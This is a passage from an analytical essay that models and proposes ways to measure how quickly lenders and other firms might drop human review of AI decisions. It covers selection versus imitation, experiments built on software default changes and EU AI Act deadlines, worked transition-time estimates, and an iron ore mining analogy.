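A study too small to measure s can still rule out fast selection. If a panel with 200 firm-years and a σ of 40% finds no difference in growth between the two groups, the upper end of the 95% range for s is 0.11 a year, and the transition would take at least 40 years by selection alone. A growth advantage large enough for a three-year transition would be obvious from comparing a few dozen lenders.

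Changes of practice are much easier to measure because the analyst only has to count them, not find a small difference between two erratic averages. If 10 of 200 strict lenders drop review in a year, the rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 2.4% to 9%. A panel would therefore probably first give a useful estimate of the transmission term, which the earlier evidence suggests is the larger of the two.

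### When faster growth comes first

Even a huge panel would measure only the correlation between growth and oversight. Lenders that drop review early may have better managers or software, in which case they would have grown faster anyway, much as the early AI users at the software company that He and colleagues studied were already more productive.

Growth can also cause the loss of oversight, as it may have caused the changes in Minecraft's rules. Using the oversight level from the start of the year doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that review has no effect on growth, but some lenders dropped it because they had grown 25 percentage points faster than the others the year before and their officers were overwhelmed. If a fifth of that lead carries over into the following year, they will grow 5 points faster after dropping review, and the regression will give a spurious s of 0.05.

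The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A struggling lender may drop review to save money and keep shrinking, which would make dropping review look harmful.

If the panel goes back far enough, the analyst can check whether lenders that dropped review were already growing faster two or three years earlier, and can compare each one with lenders that had grown at a similar rate until it dropped review. Comparing each lender with itself over time also removes differences that don't change, such as a good location. But if a new chief executive drops review and improves everything else in the same month, none of these comparisons can separate the two effects, and the analyst needs a change in oversight that the lender didn't choose.

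### Default settings and legal dates as experiments

Software vendors can provide such a change when they switch a default setting for different customers at different times. Anthropic's move to auto mode comes close, since the default changed on its Team plan before its Enterprise plan. But Enterprise customers probably differ from Team customers in size and growth, so comparing the two plans would not be fair. A vendor that plans to change everyone's default could instead choose half of its customers at random to go first and wait a year before changing the rest. The burden on the vendor would be small, and any later difference in growth between the halves would come from the default or from chance.

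Not every customer would follow the default. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new default raises the share without approval from 30% to 72%, and that customers in the first half then grow 0.5 percentage points faster than the others. Only 42% of them changed their practice because of the default, so the effect of changing practice, s, is 0.005/0.42, or about 0.012. The study would also have to be larger. Detecting an s of 0.045 would take between 3,500 and 14,000 firm-years, about 5.7 times as many as if every customer followed the default.

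The estimate is valid only if the default affects growth through oversight alone. An experiment with auto mode would instead measure the effect of replacing people with an automated check, and only for commands on a developer's computer. For consequential decisions, a better partner would be a company that sells loan-processing software with a setting for whether an officer must approve each offer. The company would know its customers' settings but not their growth, so a statistical agency or financial regulator would have to link the settings to growth records.

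The estimate should include some of the effect that lax and strict lenders have on each other, although such effects are a problem in many experiments. If lax lenders grow 2 points faster than they otherwise would, and strict lenders grow 2 points slower because they lose those customers, the difference of 4 points is the s in the replicator equation. This estimate may apply only to markets with a similar mix of lenders, because the advantage of dropping review can depend on how many rivals have dropped it.

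Legal deadlines offer another way to estimate s. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027. They will bind every lender, so there will be no exempt group for comparison, but they should change lax lenders' practices more than strict lenders'. Suppose that lax lenders outgrow strict ones by 4 percentage points a year before the deadline and by 1 point afterwards, while the gap between their oversight levels narrows from 0.8 to 0.3. The growth advantage falls by 3 points as the gap falls by 0.5, which implies an s of 0.06 between no oversight and full oversight. Any advantage that lax lenders have for other reasons cancels out, as long as it stays the same.

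The growth gap between lax and strict lenders might have narrowed without the law, because fast-growing firms often slow down. The Act's later date for AI built into regulated products, August 2, 2028, provides a partial check, because makers of those products will face the duties eight months after lenders do. If the growth gap between lax and strict manufacturers narrows during those eight months, something other than the law is probably narrowing the gap among lenders too.

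This design fails if the law barely changes how much lenders review, or if lenders adjust before anyone has measured their baseline. Lenders have known the new date since July 2026, and some will begin hiring and training officers well before it, so a survey that starts in December 2027 would be too late to measure the baseline.

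## A worked estimate and what changes it most

Nobody has measured s, the growth advantage of dropping human oversight, so any transition time calculated today depends on stated assumptions and is not a forecast. The calculation is still useful because changing one assumption at a time shows which ones researchers most need to check.

Suppose that lenders with 10% of the business have dropped human review, and that dropping it makes a lender 25% more productive and causes no extra losses from errors. The 25% is Anthropic's pull-request figure, so it is probably too high for productivity. On a log scale it is 0.223, and multiplying it by the manufacturers' growth response of 0.2 gives

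s = 0.2 × 0.223 = 0.045

and a transition time of 4.39/s, or about 98 years. This calculation assumes that lax lenders get the extra growth every year, although the manufacturers got it only once. The other rows of the table change that assumption or replace it.

| Case | Yearly rise in log-odds | What happens to the share dropped, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage lasts | 0.045 | Reaches 90% in about 98 years |
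| Growth rises only once | 0.045 in the first year, then 0 | Stops at about 10.4% |
| The advantage lasts and growth responds one for one | 0.223 | Reaches 90% in about 20 years |
| The productivity gap widens by 25% every year and growth follows the level of the gap | 0.045 × years elapsed | Reaches 90% in about 14 years |
| The practice spreads as fast as approval rules among Claude Code users | 2.1 | Reaches 90% in about 2 years |

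In the fourth case, the log-odds rise by 0.045 × T²/2 over T years, and that rise reaches 4.39 when T is 14. By then lax lenders would be 23 times as productive as strict ones. The last case involves no growth advantage and applies a rate observed among individuals to whole organizations.

Losses from unreviewed mistakes would lengthen every estimated time that depends on productivity. If they cancelled half of the 0.223, for example, the 98 years would become 197.

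### Which assumptions matter most

The speed of selection depends most on the assumption that the advantage lasts. If growth responds only once to each gain, lax lenders would have to become about 3.5 billion times as productive as strict ones before selection could increase the practice's share from 10% to 90%.

The 98-year case assumes a lasting response of 0.2, which is already high compared with past estimates. Dosi and colleagues estimated the lasting response separately for 22 industries in each of four countries, and only one of the 88 estimates, for American furniture makers, is above 0.2. The median is about 0.02, which would make the transition last nearly 1,000 years. Thirty of the estimates are negative, meaning that more productive firms grew more slowly. Much of the spread is statistical noise, because some industries had few firms. Still, using 0.2 means assuming that competition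 in the AI era will reward efficiency about ten times as strongly as it did in the median industry.

The next most important factor is whether the advantage grows. If the gap kept widening steadily, the transition would take 14 years instead of 98. Even if it widened by 25% a year for only five years and then stayed constant, lax lenders would be three times as productive as strict ones, and the transition would take about 22 years.

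However, AI's steady improvement doesn't increase its share of the work while people still have the higher payoff. In a replicator calculation with assumed payoffs, Alpay and colleagues give AI a payoff of 1.0 for routine tasks, rising by 0.05 a year, against a constant 0.8 for people. For complex tasks, AI starts at 0.5 and gains 0.02 a year, while people stay at 1.2, so AI would need 35 years to catch up. AI's share of complex work therefore falls from 5% in 2025 to below 1% by 2045. Lenders might similarly drop review for small standard loans long before dropping it becomes profitable for complicated mortgages.

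The reversion rate r comes third. If s stays at 0.045 and 3% of lax lenders restore review each year, the share of lenders without review levels off near 33% and takes more than 200 years to reach 30%. If 5% restore it each year, dropping review doesn't spread. But reversion matters much less when the advantage grows. With the widening gap, a reversion rate of 0.05 delays the transition only from 14 years to 17, so growth in the advantage ranks above reversion.

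Imitation doesn't change the speed of selection, but it can easily be faster than selection. If lenders copied each other at 0.38 a year, the average rate for the innovations Mansfield studied, the combined rate of selection and imitation would be 0.425 and the transition would take 10 years instead of 98. The only change that would shorten the 98-year case more is assuming the even faster rate seen among Claude Code users. Imitation ranks fourth here only because the ranking is about selection. Its rate is also the hardest to predict, because lenders that copy successful rivals may copy strict ones after a scandal.

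The starting share matters least. If lax lenders had 1% of the business instead of 10%, reaching 90% would take 152 years instead of 98.

### Carrying ranges through the calculation

Multiplying middle values for several uncertain inputs can give a badly misleading picture, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows. The paper examines the Drake equation, which multiplies seven uncertain factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. A simplified example in the paper multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star, where each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. By that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 stars with intelligent life, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible.

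When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range and repeated the calculation many times, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The single-value calculation had left out the cases in which several factors were low together. The same problem appeared when they randomly recombined published values for each factor of the Drake equation. The mean number of civilizations was 53 million, but the median was 100.

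A simulation for oversight would work the same way. The analyst chooses a range for each input, draws one value from each, calculates s, and records either the transition time or that the practice never reaches 90%. Repeating this several thousand times gives a distribution of times. With only a few values for each input, the calculation can be done by hand. The table gives the transition time in years, rounded to two significant figures, for three productivity gains and three lasting growth responses, assuming no reversion. The lowest response is the estimate for American start-ups, and the 4% gain is the rough figure for releases instead of pull requests.

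| Lasting growth response | Gain of 4% | Gain of 10% | Gain of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 3,900 | 1,600 | 680 |
| 0.2 | 560 | 230 | 98 |
| 1 | 110 | 46 | 20 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, which is an arbitrary assumption, the median time is 230 years. But putting the average of the nine values of s, 0.049, into the formula gives 90 years, and seven of the nine combinations take longer than that.

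The average s is misleading because the fastest combination contributes half of the total across all nine. A combination with an s of 0.001 barely lowers the average, even though it implies a transition lasting thousands of years. The average s also gives the wrong forecast for any particular date. After 90 years, it puts the share of organizations that have dropped oversight at 90%, while the average share across the nine combinations is 51%. Averaging the transition times instead gives too much weight to the slowest combinations, which pull the mean up to 800 years. A regulator would learn more from the chance that the transition finishes within a fixed period, which is one in nine for 25 years.

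Reversion makes single values even less informative. If r is equally likely to be 0, 0.01 or 0.05, there are 27 combinations. The unreviewed share of lending eventually passes 90% in ten, the practice doesn't spread in eleven, and the share levels off between 48% and 90% in the other six. Averaging s and r gives a stable mixture with 59% of lending unreviewed, but none of the 27 combinations ends near that figure.

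The draws should also allow for correlation between inputs. Better AI could raise the productivity gain from dropping review, and it could also raise the growth response by letting firms expand without hiring. In the extreme case, low gains occur only with low responses and high gains only with high ones, which leaves the 3,900-year, 230-year and 20-year combinations. The median is still 230 years, but the average s now implies 54 years. Drawing the two inputs independently would therefore understate the chance of both very fast and very slow transitions.

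### Copying out of fear of being outcompeted

At 2.1 a year, the practice would spread nearly 50 times as fast as it would with an s of 0.045. Even the by-product coke oven, the slowest innovation in the earlier table, spread more than four times as fast as it would have at 0.045. These comparisons don't by themselves establish that imitation will account for most of the spread or that competition hardly matters.

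But managers may copy their rivals because they expect to lose business if they don't. Suppose a lender would lose a third of its customers within a year if it were the only one still using human review. If every manager knows this and drops review in time, no lender loses those customers, and no selection appears in the data even though the threat of it caused the whole change. Measured selection can therefore be weak even when competitive pressure is strong.

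Economists face the same difficulty when they ask why firms in competitive markets are more productive. Backus (2020) explains in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* that competition may push managers to reduce slack, or it may move demand to productive firms until unproductive ones close. Only the second process counts as selection in the Price equation.

Iron ore mining is a good example of the first. For nearly a century, mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competition in their local steel market, because ore is expensive to transport. Then world steel production collapsed in the early 1980s, and Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago for well below the local price. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that American and Canadian mines doubled their output per worker within a few years, after a decade of almost no change. Closing the least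 productive mines contributed little to the increase, and new technology didn't contribute much either.

Most of the gain came from changes in work practices. The old rules barred machine operators from making even simple repairs and divided repair staff into nearly 30 job types, each restricted to its own tasks. Wirtz (2003), in *Mining for Missing Links*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that operators couldn't change a light bulb or a windshield wiper. Machines stood idle while operators waited for the right person, as a coding agent does while it waits for approval. At Minnesota's largest mine, repair staff fell from about half of all workers to a quarter while total employment halved, leaving about a quarter as many repair workers as before the crisis. Output returned to its earlier level.

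In Price's terms, with work practices as the trait, this was almost entirely transmission. A quarter of Minnesota's mines had stopped operating, and the owners of the rest were considering permanent closure. Schmitz reports that many miners changed their practices voluntarily in these circumstances. A researcher who looked only at which mines grew and which closed would have found weak selection and might have wrongly concluded that competition was unimportant.

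Comparisons between countries support his explanation. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2000), in *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity*, grouped iron ore producers by how likely their mines were to close. Productivity typically rose by 50% to 100% over the decade where the threat was large, and little or not at all where there was no threat. *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, a later paper by the same economists, compares producers around the Atlantic, where steel production fell by about a third, with those around the Pacific, where it barely fell. Most Atlantic ore producers doubled their productivity, while Pacific producers gained little. Brazil, an Atlantic producer with low costs, faced little pressure and, according to Wirtz, didn't improve. If the mines had only been copying a fashionable way of working, their gains would not have followed the threat of closure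 so closely.

The objection is therefore serious, but lenders and software companies may not face a threat of this kind. The mines had one kind of customer, and a rival was offering those customers the same product for less. Among the manufacturers that Dosi and colleagues studied, firms with very different productivity survived side by side for years. Managers can also overestimate the danger of falling behind, and they would then drop oversight even though keeping it would have done their firms little harm.

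Other organizations drop approvals for reasons unrelated to their rivals. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and had begun to bypass them entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips those prompts, but this isn't evidence that anyone feared losing customers.

To separate fear of rivals from ordinary imitation, researchers could look for a sudden threat that reaches some lenders and not others. Suppose a regulator licenses an online lender that reviews nothing, only in certain regions. In those regions, the share of strict lenders that drop review each year rises from 4% to 12%, while elsewhere it stays at 4%. Lenders everywhere can read about the newcomer and use the same software, so imitation or fatigue with prompts should raise the rate in both places. The difference would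 suggest that the threat accounts for two-thirds of the decisions to drop review in the exposed regions. If lenders start dropping review before the newcomer has taken any customers, they are acting on expected losses, which the selection term can't measure.

The same study could test whether the fear is justified by following the lenders that keep review in exposed regions. If they shrink quickly, competitive pressure is strong even though few lenders have felt it. If they keep their customers for several years, their rivals overreacted. However, the lenders that keep review may be those whose customers value a human decision most, so their survival would not prove that every lender could have done the same. To help measure how far managers misjudge the pressure, the study could ask them beforehand how much business they would expect to lose by keeping review, then compare their answers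 with what happened to the lenders that kept it.
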